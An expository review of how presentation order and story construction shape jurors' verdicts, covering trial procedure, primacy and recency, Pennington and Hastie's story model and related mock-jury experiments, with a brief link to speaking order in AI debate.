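# Story construction, coherence and order effects in jurors' verdicts, and what they imply for turn order in AI debate

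## In what order does a trial run, and what are primacy and recency?

In a jury trial, two opposing parties argue over the facts before a group of ordinary citizens, who decide between them. One party goes first and the other last, and the jurors learn about the events piecemeal, in whatever order the witnesses testify. Psychologists have run experiments since at least the 1950s to find out whether this order affects the verdict. Computer scientists now face much the same problem in AI debate, a method introduced some sixty years later, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.

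### The stages of a trial

The California Courts' *Criminal trial overview* gives the usual American sequence for a criminal case. Both sides question potential jurors and pick twelve. Each side then makes an opening statement, which outlines what it plans to show. According to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*, lawyers may not argue in these statements and must keep to facts that the evidence will prove. The prosecution opens first and the defence follows, although in some states the defence may wait until the prosecution has finished presenting its case. Jurors in those states may therefore hear all of the prosecution's evidence before anyone outlines the defence's case.

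The prosecution then calls its witnesses, and the defence cross-examines each of them. When the prosecution has finished, the defence may call its own witnesses but does not have to, and in California the jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him or her. If the defence presents a case, the prosecution may call witnesses in reply.

Closing arguments come next, and they are the lawyers' first chance to try to persuade the jury. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* describes their chief purpose as presenting the evidence "in logical and comprehensible order". The evidence needs ordering because it has come in pieces from different witnesses, such as a police officer, a neighbour and a pathologist, and nobody has yet been free to argue about how the pieces fit together. Neither the closing arguments nor the opening statements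 are evidence.

The judge then instructs the jury on the law, including the legal definition of the crime, so jurors usually get the full legal test only after they have heard all the evidence. They then discuss the case in private and vote. In a criminal case they must all agree, and if they cannot, the judge may declare a mistrial. The same federal handbook advises jurors not to try to make up their minds before they deliberate, on the ground that people who have reached a preliminary conclusion hesitate to give it up. Much of the research on order tests some version of this psychological claim.

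### Why the prosecution goes first

The party that brings a case to court carries the burden of proof, which means it must prove its claim or lose. The defendant can win without proving anything. In a criminal trial, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil trial, where one private party typically sues another, the plaintiff only has to show that the greater weight of the evidence supports its claim.

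This asymmetry explains most of the running order. A defendant cannot sensibly answer a case before the prosecution has made it, and there may be nothing to answer if the prosecution's evidence is too weak. In England, rule 25.9 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020), since replaced by a newer set, allowed the judge to direct the jury to acquit at the end of the prosecution evidence if no reasonable court could properly convict on it. American lawyers also cite the burden of proof to justify giving the prosecution the last word in closing argument, but *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?* (2000) disputes this reasoning. In New York the defence sums up first and the prosecution last, while the English rule gave the defendant the final speech.

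The order is still a convention. In *State v. Temple* (1981), which Holbrook discusses in *Who Goes First?*, the North Carolina Supreme Court held that the order of presentation is a rule of practice and that a judge may depart from it when justice requires. Holbrook was writing about hearings on whether to exclude evidence, where the order is more often disputed. He notes that at a full trial, a defendant made to go first could object to having to decide whether to testify before hearing the state's evidence.

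Holbrook also mentions a tactical reason to prefer going second. The first party has already committed to a position, so the second can concentrate on that position's weakest parts. This benefit comes from the second speaker changing what they say after hearing the first, not from the listener's psychology. "Last-word advantage" is a useful name for any gain from speaking last, whatever the cause, and it covers more than the effects psychologists usually have in mind.

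Court records are little help in measuring the effect of order, because the prosecution nearly always presents its evidence first. A high conviction rate could reflect strong cases, an advantage from going first, or cases strong enough to win despite a disadvantage from going first.

### Primacy and recency

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* defines an order effect as a change in judgment that comes from the sequence of the information while its content stays the same. In one of its examples, physicians saw both laboratory results and a physical examination, but reached different diagnoses depending on which came first.

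In a primacy effect, evidence or argument has more influence on a decision because it came early. In a recency effect, it has more influence because it came late. To detect either, an experimenter needs two groups that receive the same material in different orders. Suppose one group reads the prosecution's evidence first and the other reads the defence's first. If the prosecution-first group convicts more often, that is primacy, and if the defence-first group does, that is recency. Equal conviction rates mean no net effect, though primacy and recency effects of the same size could be cancelling out.

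Memory researchers use "primacy" and "recency" in a different sense, which causes confusion. People who learn a list tend to recall its first and last items better than those in the middle, and these researchers call the advantage for the first items "primacy" and the advantage for the last items "recency". *Evaluating the validity of testimony* uses the terms in this sense, and separately discusses how early information can change the way people take in what follows. A juror could remember the first witness best and still base the verdict on the seventh witness's testimony.

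An experiment by Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, separates the two kinds of effect. Their 186 participants learned over 24 episodes whether a fictitious medicine caused a side effect such as dizziness. For some, the medicine had a strong effect in the first twelve episodes and none in the last twelve; for the others, the order was reversed. Everyone did the task twice, once in a single sitting and once with one episode a day.

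In the single sitting, participants remembered what had happened in the first episode better than in the middle ones, and they were better at saying when the first and last episodes had occurred. Yet Rottman and Zhang found no significant lean towards the early or late episodes on any of the five measures of how strongly participants thought the medicine acted. In the 24-day version, the memory advantages shrank or disappeared, and four of the five measures leaned towards the recent episodes. The participants weren't judging a crime, but these results are a good reason not to infer what will sway jurors from what they will remember. Rottman and Zhang also point out that a memory test can show primacy and recency at once because it yields a score for every item, whereas a single overall judgment can show only one of them or neither.

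### Order of what?

Studies of "order" in trials change different things, though reviews often put their results side by side. Some move a single item of evidence. Costabile and Klein (2005), for example, had either the first or the last witness give the same incriminating evidence. Others leave each side's evidence intact and switch which side goes first. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) showed participants four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, keeping the sequence within each set fixed and changing only which set came first.

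Researchers can also rearrange the evidence without favouring either party's position, by presenting it in the order the events happened (story order) or the order the witnesses gave it at trial (witness order). The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, whose story model holds that jurors turn the evidence into a causal story, studied such rearrangements. Qiao and Lagnado distinguish this from their own question of which side goes first.

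Then there are the lawyers' speeches. An experimenter can swap the closing arguments and leave every item of evidence where it was.

In a real trial these all go together, which is probably why people often confuse them. The party that calls the first witness has normally also made the first opening statement. But a result about one does not carry over to another. If mock jurors convict more often when the prosecution's evidence comes second, that does not show that a prosecutor gains from a second closing speech, because by then the jurors have heard all the evidence.

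### How mock-jury experiments work

The ideal test would run one trial before many juries, half of them with the order reversed. No court would try a defendant this way, so researchers use mock jurors, who decide a simulated case. The researcher writes or films a case, assigns participants at random to one version or another, collects a verdict and often a rating of the probability of guilt, and compares the groups. With enough participants, random assignment should produce groups that differ in little except the order of what they saw, so a large gap in their verdicts is hard to explain any other way.

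Participants sometimes do fairly little. Those in Qiao and Lagnado's experiments signed up through an online recruitment service and read a written summary of a case. It was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003. The task took nine minutes and paid £1.50.

This is common. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, counted 113 jury simulations in the first twenty years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. Of these, 65% used students as jurors, 55% presented the trial in writing, and two used live actors. The share using student jurors rose over the period, and videotaped trials became somewhat less common even as video equipment got cheaper.

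Studies of whether this matters are fairly reassuring on two counts. Bornstein found 26 studies that compared students with other adults. The two groups reached different verdicts in only five of them, usually because the students were more lenient. Of eleven studies that compared ways of presenting the trial, three found a difference in verdicts, and their results conflicted on whether more realism led to more convictions or fewer.

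Mock trials are much shorter than many real ones. A real trial can last from a day to many months, according to California Courts, while the most realistic of the ten studies and mock trials pooled in *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* used videos of about an hour. The shorter length may not matter for many research topics, but order effects depend on how much the early material still influences people when they decide, and a nine-minute task barely tests that. Rottman and Zhang found recency effects in judgment only when the episodes were spread over weeks. This at most suggests that duration matters, because the difference between the fast and slow versions was not statistically significant in their main analysis.

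Many mock jurors also never deliberate. *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a systematic review, found no study in its field that required them to. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* defends skipping this stage on the grounds that, in earlier work, at most 15% of individual jurors changed their minds while deliberating. If that figure holds generally, a juror's private verdict is a good guide to their final vote. It is a poorer guide to the jury's verdict, because when twelve people must agree, two of them changing sides can decide the case.

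Mock jurors also know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* lists this among its limitations, along with the legal restrictions that largely rule out research on real jurors in England and Wales. Where the law is more permissive, researchers have interviewed jurors after the verdict, though memory may have distorted their accounts by then. A few researchers have run experiments inside real trials, for instance by letting some juries take notes, but reversing the order of the two sides' cases would be a far more drastic change.

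### Was the verdict right?

Even a researcher with full access to real juries would have no list of correct verdicts to compare theirs against. A case goes to trial because the facts are in dispute, and the verdict is often the most authoritative finding about them that anyone will ever make. Jurors don't have to explain their verdict, and their decision on the facts is usually final. Courts occasionally overturn a conviction, as they did Sally Clark's, but overturned convictions are not a random sample of mistaken verdicts.

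It isn't obvious what a correct verdict would be. "Not guilty" means that the prosecution failed to convince the jury beyond a reasonable doubt, so a jury that acquits a guilty person on weak evidence has done its job properly but got the facts wrong. Most mock trials also have no true answer to whether the defendant committed the crime. If two groups hear the same evidence in different orders and convict at different rates, we can conclude that order changed some of the decisions, but usually not which order led to better ones.

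AI debate does not always have this handicap. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Later versions sometimes use a weaker AI model as the judge. In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents tried to convince it. The experimenters could measure its accuracy because they knew what each digit was. Unlike a court, the designer of a debate can also change who speaks first or have both sides write at once.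 Trials and AI debates both raise the question of whether speaking order changes the decision when the content stays the same. The effect of order is hard to isolate in either setting, because speakers usually change what they say after hearing the other side.

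## How do jurors turn evidence into a story?

Jurors at the same trial hear the same witnesses in the same order and still disagree. The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth points out that in most cases the evidence does not produce a unanimous first vote. Researchers have had little success predicting verdicts from jurors' attitudes and personalities. Pennington and Hastie argue that jurors disagree because they turn the testimony into a story about what happened and then judge the story, and two people can build quite different stories from the same testimony.

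In their chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Pennington and Hastie explain why a trial leads jurors to build stories. The evidence comes in pieces, out of sequence and with gaps. Often no witness saw some of the critical events, and the rules of evidence may exclude evidence of what people felt or wanted. Many statements mean little until a juror considers them alongside several others. The story model has three stages: the juror builds a story, learns which verdicts are available, and picks the verdict that best matches the story.

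### Building a story and choosing a verdict

Jurors build a story from the testimony, their knowledge of similar events, and their expectations about what a complete story contains. Pennington and Hastie call these expectations an episode schema. In an episode, an initiating event gives a person a goal, the person acts on it, and the action has a consequence. Certain states, such as fear, accompany these steps. Any part of an episode can itself be a smaller episode, so a full story is a hierarchy, with the main events at the top and the details underneath.

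A juror who expects this pattern will notice when a piece is missing. If a witness describes a man picking up a knife and nobody explains why, the juror supplies a goal. Jurors seem to fill gaps like this often. In interviews described in an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, 45% of the events that jurors mentioned when explaining their verdicts had never come up in the testimony. The jurors together recalled 93% of the facts accurately, so poor memory wasn't the reason.

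What a juror adds to the story depends on the juror's existing beliefs about the world. Hastie and Pennington's *The O.J. Simpson Stories* applies this to the trial of the former American football star, whom a jury acquitted of two murders in 1995. The defence suggested that a racist detective had planted blood evidence. Hastie and Pennington suspect that African American jurors found this story easier to construct and believe because they knew of many more cases of police misconduct. They had only sketchy information about the jurors, and they call their analysis speculative.

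Jurors usually can't begin the second stage until the judge instructs them, and they must learn the abstract definitions of the verdicts after hearing them only once. Pennington and Hastie think that a juror stores each verdict as a short list of features covering who did it, in what state of mind, in what circumstances and by what actions. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), they note that these features correspond closely to the parts of an episode. A state of mind such as intent to kill corresponds to a goal. The correspondence makes it easier to compare a story with a legal definition.

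Jurors also bring their own ideas of what a crime looks like. Hastie and Pennington write in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that many people hear "kidnapping" and think of a stolen child and a ransom note. Jurors convict less often when a case meets the legal definition but doesn't resemble this picture.

In the final stage, the juror checks the story against each verdict's features. For instance, a verdict of self-defence may require that the defendant was "unable to escape". If the juror's story has him "pinned against a wall", the juror has to decide whether that counts as being unable to escape. If the story does not satisfy every required feature of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should default to not guilty.

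Jurors can misapply the law even when their story is accurate. In Pennington and Hastie's research, some jurors had to apply the requirement that a defendant "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They often concluded that the defendant should never have been at the scene and so had lost the right to claim self-defence. Hastie and Pennington consider this a misreading of the law.

### One stabbing, two stories

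Much of the research used one murder case, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, which Pennington and Hastie adapted from a real trial. *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning* (Pennington and Hastie, 1980) summarises the evidence.

Frank Johnson and Alan Caldwell were drinking in the same bar one afternoon. A woman asked Johnson for a lift and he agreed, which angered Caldwell. Caldwell pulled out a straight razor and threatened to kill Johnson. Johnson left and spent the rest of the afternoon and early evening with his wife and six children. At some point he put a fishing knife in his pocket. He later testified that he often carried it to keep it away from the children.

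Late that evening a friend, Dennis Clemens, suggested a drink at the same bar. Johnson was reluctant and told him about the threat, but they went. They looked for Caldwell's car before going in, and Johnson said they would have stayed out if they had seen it. Caldwell arrived about an hour later, and he and Johnson went outside. Caldwell punched Johnson and knocked him against a wall. Johnson said that Caldwell then drew the razor, though some witnesses saw no razor. Johnson pulled his knife, and either he stabbed Caldwell or Caldwell lunged onto the blade. Caldwell died, and the pathologist found the razor in his back pocket.

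The judge offered four verdicts: first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter, and not guilty by reason of self-defence. Two mock jurors, numbered 128 and 109 in the study, saw the same film of this trial, but one chose first-degree murder and the other chose not guilty. The table sets out their stories. The events outside the bar come from diagrams in Byrne (1995), *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*.

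| | Juror 128 | Juror 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's reaction to the threat | Humiliation | Fear |
| His goal | Revenge | To stay at home and avoid Caldwell |
| Why he takes the knife | To retaliate | To scare Caldwell off |
| Why he returns to the bar | To find Caldwell | His friend asks him to come |
| Outside the bar | Caldwell hits him and he stabs Caldwell | Caldwell hits him and draws a razor, and he shows the knife to protect himself |
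| Verdict | First-degree murder | Not guilty, self-defence |

The disagreement is mainly about Johnson's motive, which no witness could have observed. Juror 128 inferred that Johnson wanted revenge by imagining being in his place. The juror would never have gone back after being threatened with a razor except for revenge, and Johnson went back. The juror rejected pride as a motive because they thought a man acting out of pride would not need a knife.

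Juror 109 inferred Johnson's state of mind from what he did between his two visits to the bar. Johnson had been to the park with his family, come home and eaten supper, so the juror concluded that he was calm and not out for revenge. The juror reasoned that if Johnson had gone home to fetch a weapon, he would have returned to the bar straight away.

Each motive leads to a verdict. First-degree murder requires premeditation, which a plan for revenge supplies. A frightened man who tries to avoid his enemy and draws a knife only when attacked has a good claim to self-defence. Pennington and Hastie note that the first half of both stories, up to the return to the bar, contains virtually the same episodes, but the jurors connected them differently.

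### Which story does a juror accept, and how firmly?

A juror may construct several stories but normally settles on one. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington name two principles that govern which story a juror accepts. One is coverage, which is how much of the trial evidence the story accounts for. A revenge story that ignored the quiet family evening would have worse coverage than one that explained it.

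The other is coherence, which has three parts:

- **Consistency:** the story contradicts neither itself nor evidence that the juror believes. The razor in Caldwell's back pocket is a problem for the self-defence story, because a man who dies while threatening someone with a razor would not normally have put it away.
- **Plausibility:** the story fits what the juror knows about how the world usually works. Juror 128 found it implausible that a man would go back for a quiet drink where someone had just threatened to kill him.
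- **Completeness:** the story has all its expected parts, joined by motives and plans. A story in which Johnson merely happened to have a knife on him relies on coincidence, and so is less complete than one that explains why he took it.

Coverage and coherence also affect how confident the juror is in the accepted story. Confidence is higher when only one coherent story explains the evidence, which is called uniqueness. A juror who finds the revenge story slightly better than the self-defence story may accept it, but will be less sure of it than if there were no good alternative. Confidence also depends on goodness of fit, or how closely the story matches the features of the chosen verdict. A juror could be certain that Johnson wanted revenge and still hesitate between first- and second-degree murder.

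Jurors who judge this way could easily believe a good story that rests on poor evidence. In their paper for trial judges, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to how credible witnesses are and how strongly the testimony supports the conclusions drawn from it. They advise judges to give jurors more guidance on both.

### What jurors said about their decisions

For the 1980 paper, sixty people from a Boston jury pool watched a three-hour filmed re-enactment of the Johnson trial. Each decided on a verdict alone and talked aloud about the case. Pennington and Hastie turned the transcripts into diagrams that linked events by cause, grouped them into episodes and showed the goals that the juror attributed to the characters. To find the core of a story, they looked for episodes that the juror mentioned repeatedly, described in detail and connected to many others. They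 also classified the inferences behind each conclusion, such as juror 128's comparison with his or her own likely behaviour.

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, again interviewed people from jury pools who had watched a filmed murder trial. The interviews covered the evidence, the verdict definitions and the procedures the law required jurors to follow. The jurors had organised the evidence as stories, and those who chose different verdicts told different stories. Neither their understanding of the verdict definitions nor their use of the standard of proof varied with their verdict. This matters for the theory because a looser view of murder or a lower standard of proof could also have led some jurors to convict.

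Hastie later tried the approach on civil cases in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999). Twenty college students each read one of four cases and thought aloud while deciding on punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation to punish the defendant. In one case, an employee was abducted from a poorly guarded shopping mall, and in another, boaters drowned after an inadequate product recall. Three research assistants then classified each transcript by whether the student relied mainly on a chronological narrative, a list of arguments for and against, or the legal elements in the judge's instructions.

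Fifteen of the twenty students fell into the narrative group and three into the legal-elements group. The other two could not be classified. No student relied mainly on arguments for and against. As in the Johnson case, students often completed the story by inferring a motive. All the defendants were companies, and students who found them liable usually blamed the harm on corporate greed.

The students considered the legal test less thoroughly. Seventeen said they had considered whether the particular danger had occurred, but only six said they had considered whether the company fell far short of ordinary care. Only one student fully considered every element the judge had listed as necessary. Hastie suspects even these figures are too high, because he asked about each element separately and so prompted the students to claim they had thought about it.

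The sample was small, at twenty students, and they no longer had the judge's instructions in front of them when they described how they had decided, which may have made them less likely to talk in legal terms. Still, the result agrees with the interviews from the murder case, even though it came from different cases and a different kind of legal question.

### Stories or sums?

Earlier psychologists mostly described a juror's decision as a calculation. In an averaging model, each item of evidence gets a score for how strongly it points to guilt and a weight for how much it matters:

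belief in guilt = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is an item's score and w is its weight. If Johnson's knife scores 8 out of 10 with a weight of 2, and the check for Caldwell's car scores 2 with a weight of 1, the result is 6. An adding model leaves out the division. Bayesian models use probability theory instead. The juror starts with some odds of guilt and, for each item, multiplies them by how many times more likely that item would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent.

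The difficulty is choosing the score. Juror 128 thought the knife showed a plan to kill, while juror 109 thought it showed fear. Neither could have scored it without first deciding what Johnson wanted, which required the rest of the story. A more elaborate Bayesian model can let the meaning of one item depend on others, but it still needs an account of how jurors make those connections.

Hastie regards these models as useful summaries at a more abstract level, and reports that averaging models have described jurors' decisions better than Bayesian ones. An average might predict a juror's final rating quite well even if the juror had used a story to score every item. In their chapter in Klein, Pennington and Hastie also accept that simple calculation adequately describes how people judge a few independent items on a single scale they know in advance. Their examples of tasks that need no story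 include routine medical diagnosis and rating lottery gambles.

### Does the story come before the verdict?

The match between jurors' stories and their verdicts in the interviews doesn't establish that the stories caused the verdicts. Jurors might decide on some other basis, such as dislike of the defendant, and then compose a story to justify the decision.

Because an interviewer's questions can prompt a story, Pennington and Hastie ran a second study with a memory test. Mock jurors gave a verdict and then said which of a set of sentences they had heard at the trial. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences that had not been in the evidence. Pennington and Hastie concluded that people build stories without being asked to. As they acknowledged in the 1987 paper, though, the memory test also came after the verdict,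 so these jurors too might have decided on a verdict before building a story. They therefore ran a third experiment, in which they rearranged the evidence to make one side's story easier to construct. Verdicts moved towards that side.

The definition of coherence is open to criticism too. Byrne points out that Pennington and Hastie never define it formally, so researchers can interpret the same story in several ways, and once they know the verdict, they tend to notice how well the story suits it. He instead computed coherence with ECHO, a program the philosopher Paul Thagard designed to model how scientists choose between theories. ECHO represents claims as points in a network and gives each a value between −1 (rejected) and +1 (accepted). Claims that explain one another raise each other's values, contradictory claims lower each other's, and the program runs until the values settle.

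Byrne entered the stories of jurors 109 and 128 into the program, along with nineteen statements from the testimony. The program reproduced both jurors' verdicts. For juror 109, self-defence came out highest at 0.40, with first-degree murder at 0.03. For juror 128, first-degree murder came out highest at 0.57, narrowly ahead of second-degree murder at 0.49. The program also accepted all of Johnson's testimony in juror 109's network and rejected nearly all of it in juror 128's. If real jurors revise their view of a witness in this way to suit the story they favour, that is a coherence shift.

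This makes coherence more precise, but only for two jurors, and Byrne chose the links between testimony and story himself. ECHO also needed the finished story as input, so it could not have predicted which story either juror would build. Adding the testimony made both stories more coherent even though they led to opposite verdicts, so a high coherence score does not guarantee that a story is true.

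*Evidence coverage and argument skills* tested coverage more directly. People on jury duty justified their verdicts in two shortened trials, and the most certain were not those who used the most evidence, contrary to what one would expect if better coverage raises confidence. But the study measured the evidence people cited when defending a verdict, and a juror's story may account for much evidence that the juror doesn't mention. The amount each person cited was also consistent across the two trials, which suggests that it partly reflects personal habit.

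### Cases the model may not fit

Pennington and Hastie mostly studied fairly ordinary criminal trials. In their paper for judges, they say they have not tested extremely violent crimes or cases with racial or political overtones, where emotion or prejudice could matter more. They add that a few mock jurors skipped parts of the process. In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, the legal scholar Lisa Kern Griffin considers the story model incomplete because trials reach the truth through a mixture of narrative and other kinds of inquiry. The three students who reasoned from the legal elements are a small example of another kind of inquiry.

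The model describes how one juror decides before any discussion. *Stories from the jury room* extends the idea to deliberation, where jurors build a shared "master narrative" and base their verdict on it. How a group gets from several private stories to a common one is a separate question.

Many defendants offer no story of their own. Their lawyers only attack the prosecution's account, which is all the burden of proof requires of them. Hastie argues that jurors in such cases build only one story, and that their confidence in it depends on how coherent it is and how well it fits the crime. The defence can then win by exposing a contradiction or a missing motive.

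Hastie also argues that a weak defence story is worse than none, because it makes the prosecution's story look better. The evidence he gave in 1999 was thin. Conviction rates were 48–54% with a weak defence story and 42–45% without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) cites a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen for the same claim.

Defence lawyers can also tell a story about something other than the crime. Hastie and Pennington identify four stories in Simpson's defence. One was about his innocent evening at home, and another blamed professional killers linked to drug dealing. The other two were about the investigation. In one, detectives settled on Simpson too early and planted blood, and in the other, careless technicians contaminated the samples. Each of these two explains how the blood evidence could implicate an innocent man,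 without identifying the killer.

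## Does a story that is easier to follow win more verdicts?

If the stories jurors build produce their verdicts, making one side's story easier to build should win that side more votes. It should win no extra votes if jurors reach a verdict on some other basis and then make up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie tested this in the late 1980s with the Johnson stabbing case, and others have since tried similar experiments with other cases.

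### What jurors think they heard

The first hint came from a memory test in which mock jurors "recognised" sentences from the story behind their own verdict, including some that nobody had said at the trial. According to a post on the blog OnFiction, participants read 119 statements from the trial. Some belonged to the prosecution's story, some to the defence's, and others to both or neither. After giving a verdict, the participants took a surprise memory test, which included statements that weren't in the trial but followed from one of the stories.

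The false recognitions are more revealing than the correct ones. A juror who had only listened more closely to the prosecution would recognise more of its statements, but should also be better at rejecting statements it never made. A juror who accepted both kinds was probably checking each statement against a story. Hastie adds that a statement's place in the story and its links to other evidence helped predict how quickly participants responded to it and how important they thought it was.

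Because the test came after the verdict, though, Pennington and Hastie still had to change the story and see whether the verdict changed too.

### Rearranging the evidence

Pennington and Hastie varied how easy the story was to follow by changing the order of the evidence but not its content. In their study, reported in 1987, 130 college students listened to a recorded summary of the Johnson trial. It had fifty sentences of prosecution evidence, then fifty of defence evidence, and then a judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty.

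Some students heard a side's fifty sentences in story order, as the events happened, and others in witness order, as at the original trial. Pennington and Hastie varied the order separately for each side, which made four groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that convicted.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
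| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. When the prosecution used it, the conviction rate was 15 or 28 percentage points higher, depending on how the defence evidence was arranged. When the defence used it, the rate was 19 or 32 points lower, depending on how the prosecution evidence was arranged. There was no statistical evidence that the benefit to one side depended on the other side's arrangement. The groups with the highest and lowest conviction rates were 47 points apart, although they had heard the same hundred sentences.

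If the groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 students, so chance alone could easily move any one rate by 17 points in either direction. The 47-point gap is much too big to be due to chance, but the 15-point gap, taken alone, could be. The difference between 59% and 63% means very little.

The students also rated each side's case as stronger when its evidence was in story order, and their rating of one side depended on how the other side's evidence was arranged. Pennington and Hastie, in their chapter in Klein, take this as support for uniqueness, the idea that jurors are surer of a story when it has no good rival.

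The confidence ratings are harder to reconcile with uniqueness. Whatever their verdict, students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than students who heard one side or neither in that order. They could easily build two stories, which should have made them less sure of either. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this result, though they still read it as evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. Perhaps people feel more certain when they can follow everything they hear, in which case a juror's confidence may partly depend on how clearly the lawyers presented the case.

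### Could better memory explain the result?

Memory could also explain the effect of story order. Jurors may remember an orderly account better than a jumbled one and then vote for the side whose evidence they remember. They could do this by adding up whatever evidence came to mind, without building a story.

*Explaining the Evidence* (Pennington and Hastie, 1992) reports three more experiments, the first of which addresses this objection. Later writers sometimes confuse that experiment with the one on the hundred sentences. For example, Hastie cites the 1992 paper for the contrast between story order and witness order, but OnFiction places that contrast in a 1988 journal article, together with the memory test. According to Qiao and Lagnado, the 1992 work compared story order with an order based on issues, which makes the sequence of events harder to follow.

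Again, the ease of building a story affected verdicts, but participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. Better memory for the favoured side's evidence therefore can't explain its extra votes. Pennington and Hastie conclude that verdicts differed because of how participants had organised the evidence.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but equal memory doesn't rule out every alternative. Jurors might find an account more believable because it is easy to follow, or think better of the lawyer who presents it. Either could change a verdict without the juror building a causal story. The memory test may also have missed small differences.

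The experiment also included evidence about credibility. The effect of this evidence on jurors depended on how easy the story was to build. This is hard to explain with a simple adding or averaging model, which gives each item of evidence a fixed weight that shouldn't change when the other items are rearranged.

In the other two experiments, Pennington and Hastie varied how participants evaluated the evidence. When participants made one overall judgment at the end, the story model described their judgments better than Bayesian or linear updating models did. When they made a judgment after each block of evidence, a simpler model worked, in which they adjusted their current opinion up or down for each new block. Story completeness also had more influence in the conditions that made story building more likely.

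So people don't always decide by building a story, and repeatedly asking them for a rating may discourage it. Real jurors normally give one verdict at the end, which is closer to the condition in which the story model did well.

Qiao and Lagnado's experiments partly support this contrast. Participants estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of guilt that each person's estimates implied. People who responded after every item stayed fairly close to the calculated probability. Among those who judged each side's evidence as a whole, people who saw the prosecution's evidence first put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, compared with a calculated 63%. People who saw the defence's evidence first showed no such gap, so judging evidence as a whole doesn't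 always lead people away from Bayes' rule.

### Does the effect appear in other cases?

Mugno, Klemfuss and Lyon (2016), in *Attorney Questions Predict Jury-eligible Adult Assessments of Attorneys*, tested a related idea with transcripts from child sexual abuse trials in Los Angeles. Each of 171 students read one excerpt in which a lawyer questioned a child. In some excerpts the questions followed the order of events and used words such as "before" and "next", while in others the lawyer kept switching topics. The children mostly answered with a single word or phrase, often yes or no, and the researchers edited the answers to give similar amounts and kinds of information in both versions.

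On six-point scales, students who read the orderly questioning gave higher ratings for:

- the clarity of the storyline (3.70 against 3.21)
- the child's credibility (4.03 against 3.51)
- the lawyer's performance (3.75 against 3.19).

The way someone else asked the questions made the child seem more credible. This makes it more plausible that story order works partly by improving people's opinion of the witness or the lawyer.

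The orderly questions did not change verdicts, however. Mugno and colleagues suggest that verdicts had too little room to differ, because 69% of the students would have convicted. That may be part of the reason, but verdicts did differ depending on which side asked the questions. The odds of a guilty vote were about five and a half times as high among students who read questioning by the prosecution as among those who read cross-examination by the defence.

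The excerpts with orderly questions also described only one incident of abuse each, while those with frequent topic switches described three on average, including some rapes. The more serious allegations may have pushed students towards conviction and hidden a benefit from the clearer storyline. The students also saw only one lawyer's questions, so they had no rival story to compare. The study is therefore weak evidence against an effect on verdicts, though it does show that a clearer story does not always lead to more convictions.

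Lawyers' arguments may be a better place to look for the effect, because lawyers can arrange them freely. Mugno and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Voss, Wiley and Sandak in which people were more likely to think the defendant guilty when the prosecutor's argument followed the order of events. This agrees with Pennington and Hastie's result, although it concerns the order of a lawyer's argument rather than the order of the evidence.

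### Where does a witness's credibility come in?

A good story can still depend on a witness who is lying. Hastie and Pennington think jurors give too little weight to this danger, and others have criticised the story model for not explaining how jurors judge credibility. Connor Desai and Lagnado, in *That's not the whole story*, add that the model does not specify how items of evidence relate to the parts of a story. In the Johnson case, for example, a juror who hears that Caldwell drew a razor has to decide whether he did or Johnson made it up. Looking for a coherent story doesn't settle how much to trust Johnson.

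Connor Desai, Reimers and Lagnado (2016), in *Consistency and credibility in legal reasoning*, studied this with a real assault case. The defendant admitted punching a man but claimed self-defence. The alleged victim said he had drunk only four pints, was not drunk and had not provoked the defendant. In one version of the transcript, nobody contradicted him. In the other, his friend said he had drunk eight pints, a police officer said he seemed drunk, and a bartender saw him push the defendant first.

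In the first study, which had 126 participants, these contradictions reduced the victim's average credibility from 62 to 42 on a 100-point scale and the average probability of guilt from 72% to 59%. In a second study with 137 participants, the victim's credibility fell from 65 to 50, but the drop in the probability of guilt, from 74% to 68%, was not statistically significant.

People evidently pay attention to whether witnesses contradict one another. It's less clear that this counts against the story model, because the bartender did more than make the victim look unreliable. If he was right about the push, the victim had started the fight, which changes the story of what happened. Participants in the first study also gave ratings after each of twenty statements. In Pennington and Hastie's experiments, stories were less useful for predicting judgments when people responded in a similar way.

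Connor Desai and colleagues propose adding a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims connected by probabilities. Their network connects the three contradictory statements to the questions of whether the victim was drunk, whether he was credible and whether he provoked the defendant. Changing one answer changes the probability of the others.

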